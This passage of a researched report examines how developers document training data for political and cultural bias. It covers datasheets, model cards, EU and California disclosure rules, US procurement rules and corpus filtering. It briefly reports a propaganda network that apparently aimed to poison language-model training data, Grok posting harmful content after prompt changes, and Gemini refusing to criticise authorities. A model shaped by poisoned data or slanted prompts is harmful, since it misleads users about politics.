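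| Veltish share | 5% | 0.1% | Factual questions about Veltia, in Veltish and English |
| Websites with Veltish political text | 50, with 2% each | 45 with 2% each, 10 with 1% each | None |
| Who wrote the political text | 50 newsrooms, 2% each | State news agency 90%, ten newsrooms 1% each | The same political questions in Veltish and English, compared for how much they favour the government |
| Dates of the political text | 2008 to 2025 | 2022 to 2025 | Questions about events before and after 2022 |
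| Veltish pages that filters removed | 20% | 85% | Reading a sample of the removed pages |

A developer who published only the first two rows would describe both corpora in the same words. The third row shows that corpus A has 50 times as much Veltish text as corpus B. A model trained on corpus B may make mistakes about Veltia's parties and laws, or repeat what English-speaking writers think of them.

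The number of websites doesn't reveal the main difference. A common measure of concentration is the effective number of sources:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Each p is one source's share of the text. Fifty equal sources give an effective number of 50, and a single source gives 1. If the developer counts each website as a source, corpus B scores 1 / (45 × 0.02² + 10 × 0.01²), or about 53, so it looks slightly more varied than corpus A. If the developer groups the text by who wrote it, corpus B scores 1 / (0.9² + 10 × 0.01²), or about 1.2.

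To calculate the second figure, the developer has to detect copied passages and trace them to their origin, as Waight and colleagues did with five-word sequences. Tracing matters because few of the pages with official wording in their study came from known government or news sites. A tester who learns that one agency wrote 90% of the political text can also check whether the model has memorised the agency's stock phrases.

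One of the two problems could also be worse than the other. If Veltish made up 5% of the text and the agency wrote 90% of the political part, the language shares would look adequate, but the model would learn from 1.8 billion tokens of official text. If Veltish made up 0.1% and many newsrooms wrote the political part, the model's ignorance of Veltish politics would be a bigger worry than slant.

Corpus B contains only 36 million tokens of the agency's text, but that could still affect a model's answers. It is about 11 times the amount of scripted news that changed Llama 2's answers about China, although text scattered across a trillion tokens may have a weaker effect. The documentation gives a tester a good reason to compare the two languages, but not enough information to predict how large the difference will be.

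### Data statements, datasheets and model cards

Three groups of researchers proposed standard forms for such information in 2018, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed one for collections of text and speech, meant to show readers which populations a dataset represents. Surveys of two conferences had found that 33% to 81% of papers didn't name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English.

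A data statement has nine fields:

- why the curators chose these texts
- the language and its regional or social variety
- the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class of the speakers or writers
- the same details for the people who labelled the data, and their training
- the time, place and intended audience
- the genre and topic
- the quality of any recordings
- anything else that matters
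- the data statements of any older datasets it includes

One of their examples shows how such a record can reveal a likely political lean. It describes about 19,000 tweets labeled for racism and sexism, some by 1,065 paid workers recruited online and others by 16 experts whom the researchers chose for their understanding of intersectional feminism. Thirteen of the experts were women, and most were native Danish speakers. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to an Australian television show, *My Kitchen Rules*. A reader can predict that a program trained on the experts' labels would apply their idea of sexism, and could test this on posts that conservatives and feminists judge differently.

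The statement also lists what is unknown, including everything about the online workers except where they lived. Bender and Friedman accept that exact details about writers may be unavailable for web text. For a corpus of billions of pages, a developer could still describe the languages, sources and dates, and mark the writers' ages and social class as unknown.

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) adapted a practice from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet that describes its characteristics and recommended uses. They list questions about a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Several would help to tell corpus A from corpus B. One is whether the dataset is a representative sample of something larger, for example in its geographic coverage. Another is whether it contains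 redundancies, and the answer should reveal the agency's copied articles. A third is whether the text dates from the same period as the crawl, since a recent crawl can contain old news.

The researchers tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, so the researchers moved the legal and ethical questions into the sections on each stage of the work. They also worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. A developer could likewise ask "Which outlets supplied the political text in each language?" instead of "Is the data politically balanced?"

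The third form is for the finished model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a one- to two-page record with nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. It mainly recommends reporting results separately for cultural and demographic groups, and for combinations such as age and gender, because a good average can hide poor results for some people.

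"Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives example cards for two programs, one that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments, for which a tester can count errors. A political question often has no correct answer, so a chat model's card would need different figures. These could include how closely its answers match survey responses by country and social group, or the balance of favourable and critical answers in each language. Combinations of groups matter too, since a model may match the views of young people and of religious people well but those of young religious people badly.

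Mitchell and colleagues allow developers to leave out much of the training data section because it "may not be possible to provide in practice". In that case they ask for a minimum, such as the distribution of the data over the relevant factors. If a developer treated language and original source as relevant factors, even this minimum would distinguish corpus A from corpus B.

None of the three forms has a field for a chat model's behaviour rules or system prompt. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) points out that model cards also lack a structured way to describe how a developer obtained its test results. This gap is serious for political tests because their results are very sensitive to the form of the questions. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that would also record which other models shaped a model and where its post-training came from.

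### How completely developers fill them in

Model cards have become common on Hugging Face, and several groups have checked their contents. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (*What's documented in AI?*, 2024) searched 32,111 cards from October 2022 for the usual sections. Chae and colleagues searched the cards of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models in January 2026 for words related to risks. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, 2026) ran an automated tool on the pages of 97,940 models. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, 2025) read the pages of 100 popular datasets on four websites.

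| Information | Share of pages that include it | Study |
|---|---|---|
| A section on training | 74.3% | Liang and colleagues |
| A section on limitations | 17.4% | Liang and colleagues |
| A section on evaluation | 15.4% | Liang and colleagues |
| At least one word about harmful bias | 36.6% | Chae and colleagues |
| The name of a dataset | 39.4% | Erfan and colleagues |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% | Erfan and colleagues |
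| How the data were sampled, cleaned or labelled | 39% | Rondina and colleagues |
| When the data were collected | 19% | Rondina and colleagues |
| Who collected the data | 8% | Rondina and colleagues |

Even these figures make the documentation look better than it is. Training sections often contain only technical settings. In Liang and colleagues' sample, just 32.7% of training sections discussed the training data. That is about 24% of all the cards in the sample, which excluded the more than half of models that had no card. A card also counts as mentioning harmful bias if it has a single sentence warning that the model "may be biased".

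Dataset pages have the same problem. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that 86% of the 100 most-downloaded datasets with documentation had text in every recommended section, but the section on social impact, biases and other limitations made up only 2.1% of the text. A dataset page can therefore have every section filled in and still contain almost nothing about whose views the data represents.

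Automated checks can also make documentation look worse than it is. Erfan and colleagues' tool found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. That can't be right, because *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found such a section in more than half of the Hugging Face model cards it examined. The tool probably fails to recognise these statements. Its figures for named datasets and limitations are more believable, but could also be too low.

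User demand doesn't seem to be enough to improve model cards. Among the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related words a card contained. The developer mattered more, as cards from Meta and Google contained many of these words and those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

Records of the people who label data are no better. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 research papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers frequently report how labellers were recruited and how much they labelled, but often omit their social background, language skills, training and pay, especially when the task was to judge a model's output. Reporting has improved over the years. However, because these are academic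 papers, they reveal little about the raters AI companies hire.

For test results, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reports that the documentation of 635 benchmarks had a median completeness of 10.7%. Developers usually publish the score but omit much of what a reader needs to interpret it.

Websites that host datasets can improve documentation by including fields for it in their forms. Rondina and colleagues found that information was often present for nearly every dataset on sites whose forms had a field for it, and for almost none on other sites. For example, all 50 datasets on two of the sites had a licence or terms of use, compared with 12 of the 25 on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could encourage people to report each language's share of the training text by adding a field for it.

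Writing a card doesn't take long either. For an experiment on downloads, a member of Liang's team wrote cards for 42 popular models, spending about 40 minutes on each. But an outsider can only collect what is already public. Measuring how much of the Veltish text came from one agency would take far longer, and only someone with access to the corpus could do it.

Strict requirements could also do harm. Bender and Friedman imagine a future in which a scientific association makes data statements compulsory. Fewer papers then appear from under-represented regions, because editors reject those with incomplete statements, and researchers reuse old datasets to copy the existing statements. Both effects would make it harder to correct an imbalance between languages. Bender and Friedman suggest helping newcomers write the statements and waiting until the practice is widespread before standardising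 it.

### Published rules and system prompts

Some companies that keep their training data secret publish the rules they want their models to follow. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. In it, Anthropic compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people of every political persuasion. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. It should also avoid false balance.

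OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024. By default, the company wants its models to take an objective point of view, describe the significant positions on a disputed subject fairly, and not steer users towards an agenda. The document includes sample requests with good and bad answers. These examples are easier to test than a general principle because a tester can send a model a similar request and compare its answer with the samples.

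xAI publishes Grok's system prompts. The company began doing so in May 2025, after Grok had brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. In July 2025, the published prompt told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and xAI removed that line after Grok posted antisemitic messages. With a dated series of prompts, a tester can ask the same questions before and after each change and see whether the answers shift.

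Anthropic and OpenAI do not specify which questions count as disputed, either in their principles or in their tests. If a company listed the political questions it treats as settled, outsiders would learn more about how its models are likely to answer than they can from a promise of balance.

A reader can check whether a model's answers fit its stated rules. The Oversight Board's test, for example, showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not apply its stated policy on political figures equally in every country. Such a check needs requests about many countries and in many languages, because a model may follow a rule well in the language its developer tests most and less well in others.

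Checking whether training followed the rules is much harder. A model may give balanced answers because the example answers were neutral for other reasons, as in WildChat, and it may give biased answers even if the developer followed the rules, since training can fail. To tell, an outsider would need the political examples, the instructions given to raters or grading models, and test results from before and after the rules came into use.

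Published system prompts are somewhat easier to check if the company also sells access to the model without its own prompt. A tester can add the published prompt, ask each question many times, and compare the answers with those from the company's chat website. A clear difference would suggest that the website uses another prompt, another version of the model or an extra filter. Similar answers would make the published prompt more credible, although it could still be missing a line that doesn't affect the answers to those questions.

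### What full release adds and what it costs

When a developer releases everything, outsiders can fill in missing fields themselves. Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus is 4.05 terabytes, and a more heavily filtered corpus of 180 gigabytes was used for the last 10% of pretraining computation. The example answers are 3 gigabytes and the preference pairs 810 megabytes, so a researcher could search all of the post-training data on a laptop. Ceron and colleagues sampled the larger collections but classified all of the English preference data.

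Random samples work less well for languages that make up little of a corpus. Suppose a language accounts for 0.1% of the documents. To estimate that share to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs a sample of about 384,000 documents (1.96² × 0.999 / (0.1² × 0.001)). This is feasible, since Ceron and colleagues classified more than that from Olmo 3's main corpus. But if 4% of the documents in the language are political, the sample will contain only about 15 of them, too few to show reliably who wrote the political text. The researcher has to find all the documents in that language first and then sample from those, which requires access to the whole corpus.

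Apertus, a fully open model that Swiss public institutions released in 2025, is a better subject for such work because it is much more multilingual. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. Those languages average about 0.02% of the text each, but their shares are very unequal, so the number of languages shows little about how much text any one of them has. A Romansh speaker could use the released materials to look up which websites supplied the Romansh text.

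Full release also lets researchers see which corpora share text. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 and Apertus have two large datasets in common, so they didn't use the two together.

Copyright liability is the most obvious drawback of full release. Rights holders can see from a published corpus which of their works a developer copied, and Gebru and colleagues warn that even a datasheet can expose its publisher to legal risks. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one lawsuit over books. A permissive licence for the model's weights doesn't remove the risk, because the owners of the training text can still make claims.

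Apertus's developers reduced this risk by leaving out pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, including pages crawled before the opt-out. This could affect the political balance of the text by increasing the share of official text, since state outlets' articles tend to be easier to collect than those of independent publishers. The developer of an open corpus can measure this effect by comparing the sources before and after the removal.

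Publishing a training corpus can compromise privacy because web pages contain names, addresses and political opinions, and a developer can't recall the corpus once other people have downloaded it. Apertus's developers filtered out personal information and used a training method that makes the model less likely to repeat passages word for word. Details about raters can also identify them. Only one of the 16 experts who labelled the tweets gave Swedish as a native language, and colleagues could probably guess who it was. Bender and Friedman suggest giving ranges instead of exact values and asking people for permission.

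Publishing a corpus could also help a company's competitors. The company may spend a great deal finding out which sources and filters produce the best model, and a rival could then copy the result. Mitchell and colleagues accept this concern and don't expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

Most of the details in the table at the start of this section are counts or descriptions, which a developer could publish without releasing anyone's text. That would avoid much of the copyright and privacy risk and some of the competitive risk. But outsiders would have to trust the counts. Gebru and colleagues state that they did not intend datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains.

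## What developers disclose and what the law requires of them

Most developers could publish much more about their training data without releasing the text itself. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tracked disclosure since 2023 with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large AI companies on what they disclose about their main models. The European Union and California have since required developers to summarize their training data, and the US government has begun asking companies that sell it language models for documents about political bias.

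### The Transparency Index

The Index has 100 indicators, each describing one piece of information and giving an example of a satisfactory disclosure. A company gets a point for each indicator it satisfies. For the third edition, published in December 2025, Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and scored 13. For six of the 13, the researchers had to gather public information themselves, with some help from an AI agent.

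The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, almost back to the first edition's 37. This doesn't mean that companies disclosed a third less, because the researchers had changed the indicators for the first time, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they made several of them harder to satisfy. They had also added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these four, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. The comparison is imperfect, because the 2024 average included five companies that the researchers didn't score in 2025.

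Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Among the nine companies scored in both years, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while IBM and Writer gained. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. This affects the scores because companies use the reports to publish new information, which in 2024 covered an average of 16.6 indicators per company.

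Twenty of the 100 indicators are about training data. A company gets one point for disclosing the data's composition by language and another for its composition by domain, such as news or computer code. Other indicators cover the five largest sources for each way of acquiring data and the instructions that data workers received. Companies tended to score poorly on disclosing where their data came from and what it contained. A company could withhold the language and domain breakdowns and still score 98, and even IBM, whose 95 is the highest score in the Index's history, missed five indicators. A reader interested in bias therefore has to look at the individual indicators as well as the total.

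The five companies that release their models' weights scored higher for transparency on average than the eight that don't, but three of the five, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, were in the bottom half. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses received about five times as many points as the rest for information about data, labour and computing. This may be because business customers ask for such documents before they sign a contract, whereas users of free chatbots have no contract to negotiate.

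### Reading the EU template for signs of cultural bias

Under the EU's AI Act, any company or institution that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The requirement has applied to new models, including open-source ones, since 2 August 2025. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They must all use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

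Copyright holders are the main intended readers, but the Commission also wants to help companies that build products on a model assess how diverse its training data are, so that they can take steps to prevent discrimination and respect linguistic and cultural diversity. It also wants to let researchers examine a model's limitations. The Commission weighed these purposes against protecting trade secrets and decided not to require disclosure of the "exact mix and composition of data sources", which is the most useful information for someone looking for cultural bias.

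| Part of the template | What the developer must provide | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion | How much text there is in any one language |
| Languages | A description, with a focus on the EU's official languages | Each language's share |
| Regional and demographic features | A description, if the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give | Whose writing the data contain, if the developer never measured it |
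| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, with links | How much of the training text each supplied |
| Licensed data | Whether there are any, and whether they are text, images, audio or video | Which publishers supplied them |
| Crawled websites | A description, and the names of the top 10% of domains by amount of content | How much came from each site |
| User data | The products that collected them | Which countries the users live in |
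| AI-generated data | The models that produced them | How much they wrote, and on what subjects |
| Data labelled by people | A description in the developer's own words | Where the labellers live and what instructions they had |
| Filtering | How the developer respects opt-outs and removes illegal content | Whose text the quality filters removed |

The upper limit of the middle size range is 10,000 times its lower limit. The two invented corpora in the previous section, one dominated by a state news agency, would have identical entries for size and languages. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares published summaries and finds that the ranges often group very different models together, but that the questions about types of source reveal differences between developers.

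The list of domains (website names, such as example.com) is potentially the most valuable part. A tester could use it to check whether government sites or one country's newspapers supply much of the text in a language. The description of crawled content should also include its "geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics", and the Commission didn't limit that field to readily available information.

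However, the list covers only pages that the developer crawled or paid someone else to crawl. Text from Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer who relied on it entirely wouldn't have to name any websites. The ranking covers all languages together, so it could also leave out most sites in a small language. A domain name doesn't always show who wrote the text, as Waight and colleagues found when they traced official Chinese wording to a biotechnology company's website.

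The filtering section has a larger gap, because the Commission expressly excludes "data selection practices" whose purpose is, for example, to make the model more capable. This exempts the kinds of quality and language filters that have removed a disproportionate share of text in some dialects and from some regions in other corpora. The template also has no field for the written principles a developer uses in post-training, or for the system prompt.

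Open Future, a European think tank, had proposed its own version of the template. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* welcomes the Commission's template for covering every training stage, but objects that the Commission replaced exact figures for size and composition with broad ranges. Its *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by staff members Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller, goes further and argues that complete summaries wouldn't expose trade secrets, because the major developers all pretrain on more or less the same public text.

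If Warso and Keller are right, the lists of domains would be nearly identical and couldn't explain why one company's model leans differently from another's. The differences would have to come from filtering, the proportions of the data mixture and post-training, about which the template requires the least disclosure. But their premise is uncertain, because the three families of open models that Ceron and colleagues studied had barely overlapping training data, although none of the three comes from the companies Warso and Keller have in mind.

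### Three summaries compared

A public summary of training content is due when a model is released. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model's release in the EU. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family and is dated 2 July, almost eight months after the first of these models reached the EU market. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes Apertus 1.5, the successor to the fully open Swiss model.

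| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3 Pro family | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | Multilingual, with "strong English coverage" | A breadth of languages, "representative of the internet in general" | 1,782 combinations of language and script |
| Regions and social groups | Aims for broad geographic coverage | No information | No information |
| Large public text datasets | Common Crawl | None named | Six named, with links |
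| Crawled websites | Types of site only | Types of site only | No list, but the datasets are public |
| Models that generated training data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | The Gemini 3 family and unnamed others | Not named |
| People who produced data | Vendors and "experienced professionals" | Google's workforce, among others | None reported |

OpenAI's phrase "strong English coverage" could describe a corpus that is 40% English, like Common Crawl, or 90% English, like Llama 2's. The company also reports "substantial representation" across the EU's official languages, which include both German and Maltese. It uses specialised models to generate data in languages with little training data. GPT-6 Astra may therefore have learned part of what it knows of a small language from model-generated text rather than text written by its speakers, and the summary gives no amounts.

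OpenAI lists types of website, including academic repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals", but doesn't name any domains, although the template requires the names of the top 10%. News sites aren't among the types listed, but news could still have come from Common Crawl or from OpenAI's partnerships, which the company says may include access to archives. Asked whether it had licensed data from rights holders, OpenAI ticked neither "yes" nor "no" and added a third box marked "Other". Readers can't tell from any of these fields which newspapers shaped the model's account of an election.

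OpenAI says its crawling ran from approximately March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in 2015. Either someone else collected the earliest pages, or the dates refer to something other than the crawl.

OpenAI also trains on conversations with people who use ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, if their privacy settings allow it. It doesn't report which countries or languages these users come from. Its list of older models that generated training data is probably the most informative disclosure for tracing a bias. If GPT-6 Astra mentioned Japan unusually often, a tester could check whether GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 did the same.

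Google's phrase "representative of the internet in general" has no agreed meaning, since estimates of each language's share of the web differ widely. Read literally, it also describes the languages the models can work with rather than each language's share of the training text. Google says the crawled sites belong to the "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". Text from a government can make a model's answers more favourable to that government, but Google's summary doesn't identify the governments. It gives a knowledge cut-off of January 2025 instead of a collection period.

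In the Oversight Board's earlier test, Gemini 3 Pro often refused to criticise authorities in restrictive places, while Gemini 3 Flash never refused. Google now states in its summary that the later models in the family, including Gemini 3 Flash, are based on Gemini 3 Pro. This supports the view that the difference came from something Google did after the main training. But because the summary covers the whole family in one document, it can't show what Google did differently for Flash.

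The Apertus summary is more useful, mainly because it links to datasets. The Swiss developers give the size of the text as 17 trillion tokens, name datasets such as FineWeb-2, and describe the subjects they emphasised, including law and medicine. They don't give each language's share or any demographic information. They say only that the amount of text in each language reflects its natural frequency on the web, so a language with few web pages has little text in the corpus. But a reader can download the linked datasets and count the text in each language.

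### Grades for the published summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin collects and grades these summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents the grading method, which gives each summary separate grades for transparency and usefulness. According to the researchers' *Methodology*, a transparent summary is clear, structured, accurate and consistent, and a useful one lets the people affected understand the training process and act on what they learn.

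Developers were slow to publish summaries of their training data. In December 2025, Warso and Keller found only brief descriptions from OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and in March 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published a summary, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press. The number of summaries rose quickly around the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 by 7 August 2026 and considered 20 to be missing, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The Lab's latest count, in *GPAI Training Transparency*, is 80 found and 46 missing.

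The count of missing summaries is preliminary, and some developers would probably dispute it. The Commission lets a developer use the same summary for several models if the content would be identical. For instance, Google names Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in its family summary, but the Lab's list of missing summaries includes what appears to be the same model. The Lab also plans to treat variants such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol as separate models, which lengthens the list. So the rise from 20 to 46 doesn't show that compliance got worse.

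The best grades went mostly to small or fully open developers, such as the French company Pleias and the makers of Apertus. Of the 64 summaries graded so far, 27 received a D+ or lower for usefulness, including every one from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* breaks the grades down by section. The usefulness scores, out of 100, for the three summaries compared above are:

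| Section | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3 Pro | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information, including languages | 90 | 54 | 93 |
| Public datasets | 7 | 0 | 100 |
| Crawled websites | 24 | 39 | 100 |

Nearly all developers disclose little useful information about the data they crawl. Of the 51 summaries with a usefulness score for their section on crawled data, 44 scored 39 or lower. In August, the Lab reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Common Crawl's archive consists of dated releases that readers can search, but most developers that used it didn't state which release they used.

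The Lab also objects to vague wording. For example, Microsoft says it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it used that measure for the model in question. Some summaries were so hard to find that the researchers came across them by accident.

A tester looking for cultural bias shouldn't rely on these grades alone. The Lab designed them largely around the needs of people with legal rights in the data, such as authors. GPT-6 Astra's general information section, for example, scores 90 for usefulness although it contains no figure for any language. OpenAI did provide its contact details, the release date and the size range in that section.

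In August, the Lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but it has since graded summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. DeepSeek-V4's summary scored zero for both transparency and usefulness on crawled data. In the model's documentation, DeepSeek describes its sources as high-quality, large-scale and diverse, and lists publicly available information on the internet as one category of pretraining data. Alibaba doesn't appear in any of the Lab's lists, although its Qwen 2.5 showed the strongest national preference in Bladon and Bent's experiment.

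### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes there that the Office had been very cooperative until then and now expects companies to have their documents ready. The Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that the requests went to more than 30 companies.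 Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and were aimed especially at companies that had not published a training-data summary or had stayed out of voluntary talks with the Office.

A missing summary is easy to prove, and so is a missing list of domains, because the template sets an exact percentage of domains to list. Vague descriptions are harder to penalise. The template requires a description of the languages in the training data but sets no minimum level of detail, so a company could argue that "strong English coverage" is enough. The Commission plans to check whether developers have filled in the form correctly, but not to examine each work in the training data. A published summary is therefore a company's own unaudited description, although the Commission could use its other powers to ask for the underlying figures.

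Critics doubt that the Office has the means to do much more soon. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

### California's training-data law

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to publish a high-level summary of the datasets behind them. The summary must include, among other things, the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, the period of collection, and whether the data include copyrighted, licensed, personal or AI-generated material. Developers may give the number of data points as a general range.

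In one respect, the law is more useful for tracing bias than the EU template. Developers must state whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and why. This could cover the quality filters that the Commission left out. But the law does not require developers to mention languages, countries or social groups, so they could comply fully without indicating whose views the data contain.

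The summaries are also too general for many of the people the law was meant to help. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok was trained on a particular drawing. A summary might name a dataset and a period to search, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. A political scientist checking whether Grok was trained on a particular party's website would have the same difficulty.

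xAI has the opposite objection, that the law demands too much. It sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment. A federal judge refused to block enforcement against the company while the case continues, and xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to reverse that decision. California replied that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. The court heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law still applies to xAI.

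The trade-secret argument depends on how much detail a "high-level summary" needs. xAI has filled in the EU template for Grok 4.5, so it can evidently describe its data in general terms without revealing what it wants to protect. But the Lab gave that summary zero for the usefulness of its section on public datasets. If a court accepted a similar description as sufficient in California, xAI's secrets would be protected but readers would learn very little.

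### Federal purchasing rules in the United States

In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which addresses political bias directly by setting two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

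That last exception makes disclosure a way to comply. The order instructs the White House's Office of Management and Budget to let companies meet the requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, test results or similar documents, and to avoid demanding the model's weights where practical. Contracts must include the two principles. If a company breaks them and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model.

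The budget office issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, in December 2025. At a minimum, agencies must obtain an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar record, instructions for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They can also ask for more detail about training, system prompts, content filters and tests for bias. The guidance gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

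These requests cover some possible sources of political lean that the EU template omits, especially system prompts and the developer's own tests. But companies give the documents to the agency buying the model and don't have to publish them. The rules also don't require a breakdown of the training text by language, country or source.

One objection is that the order itself isn't neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma and gives no example from the right, so a company that wants the contract has more reason to remove a left lean than a right one. A government can decide what to buy with public money, but companies usually sell much the same model to everyone, so a change made to satisfy a federal agency could also alter the answers the public gets. The order also doesn't define the neutral position a model might depart from, which is the difficulty Aldahoul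 and colleagues raise about the whole idea of political bias.

The word "intentionally" is also a problem, because much of the lean that researchers have measured could have arisen without anyone choosing it. For example, Bhatia and colleagues' model became more supportive of immigration after training on general-purpose example answers. A company that used such examples could truthfully tell an agency that it had built no partisan judgement into its model. The agency would learn about the lean only if it asked for test results or ran the tests itself.

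## What disclosure can correct and what it cannot

A training-data summary doesn't change the model it describes, so disclosure reduces a bias only if someone acts on the information. Researchers might trace the cause, customers might choose another model or adapt the one they have, and developers might change their data or rules because outsiders are watching.

### From a published record to a changed model

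Disclosure has helped researchers. The Allen Institute released a copy of Olmo from the supervised fine-tuning stage, which let Fernandez de Landa and colleagues see that the model's preference for Japan grew during that stage. Dodge and colleagues had the original crawl and the list of filtered words, so they could find out whose pages C4's word filter had deleted. But both teams had the data or the models themselves, and a summary that mentions "strong English coverage" would not have been enough.

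There is less evidence that customers act on documentation. Liang and colleagues added model cards to 42 popular models and report a moderate rise in downloads, so some people seem to prefer a documented model. The experiment can't show that anyone read the part about bias. Customers who want to correct a bias need the model's weights more than its documents, because they can use the weights to train it further.

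The clearest case of a developer changing its data is the Latvian company Tilde. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how it built a model with 30 billion weights for 34 European languages. Most of the text came from open corpora, so the team could list the 300 most frequent web domains in each language and check them. Others had already identified some of the worst domains. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe. Later investigators, who call it the Pravda network, counted over 3.6 million articles in 2024 and concluded that its main aim was apparently to get into the training data of language models, not to reach human readers.

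Tilde used several blacklists to remove domains, including those of the Pravda network. The team still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they used software to sort that text into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

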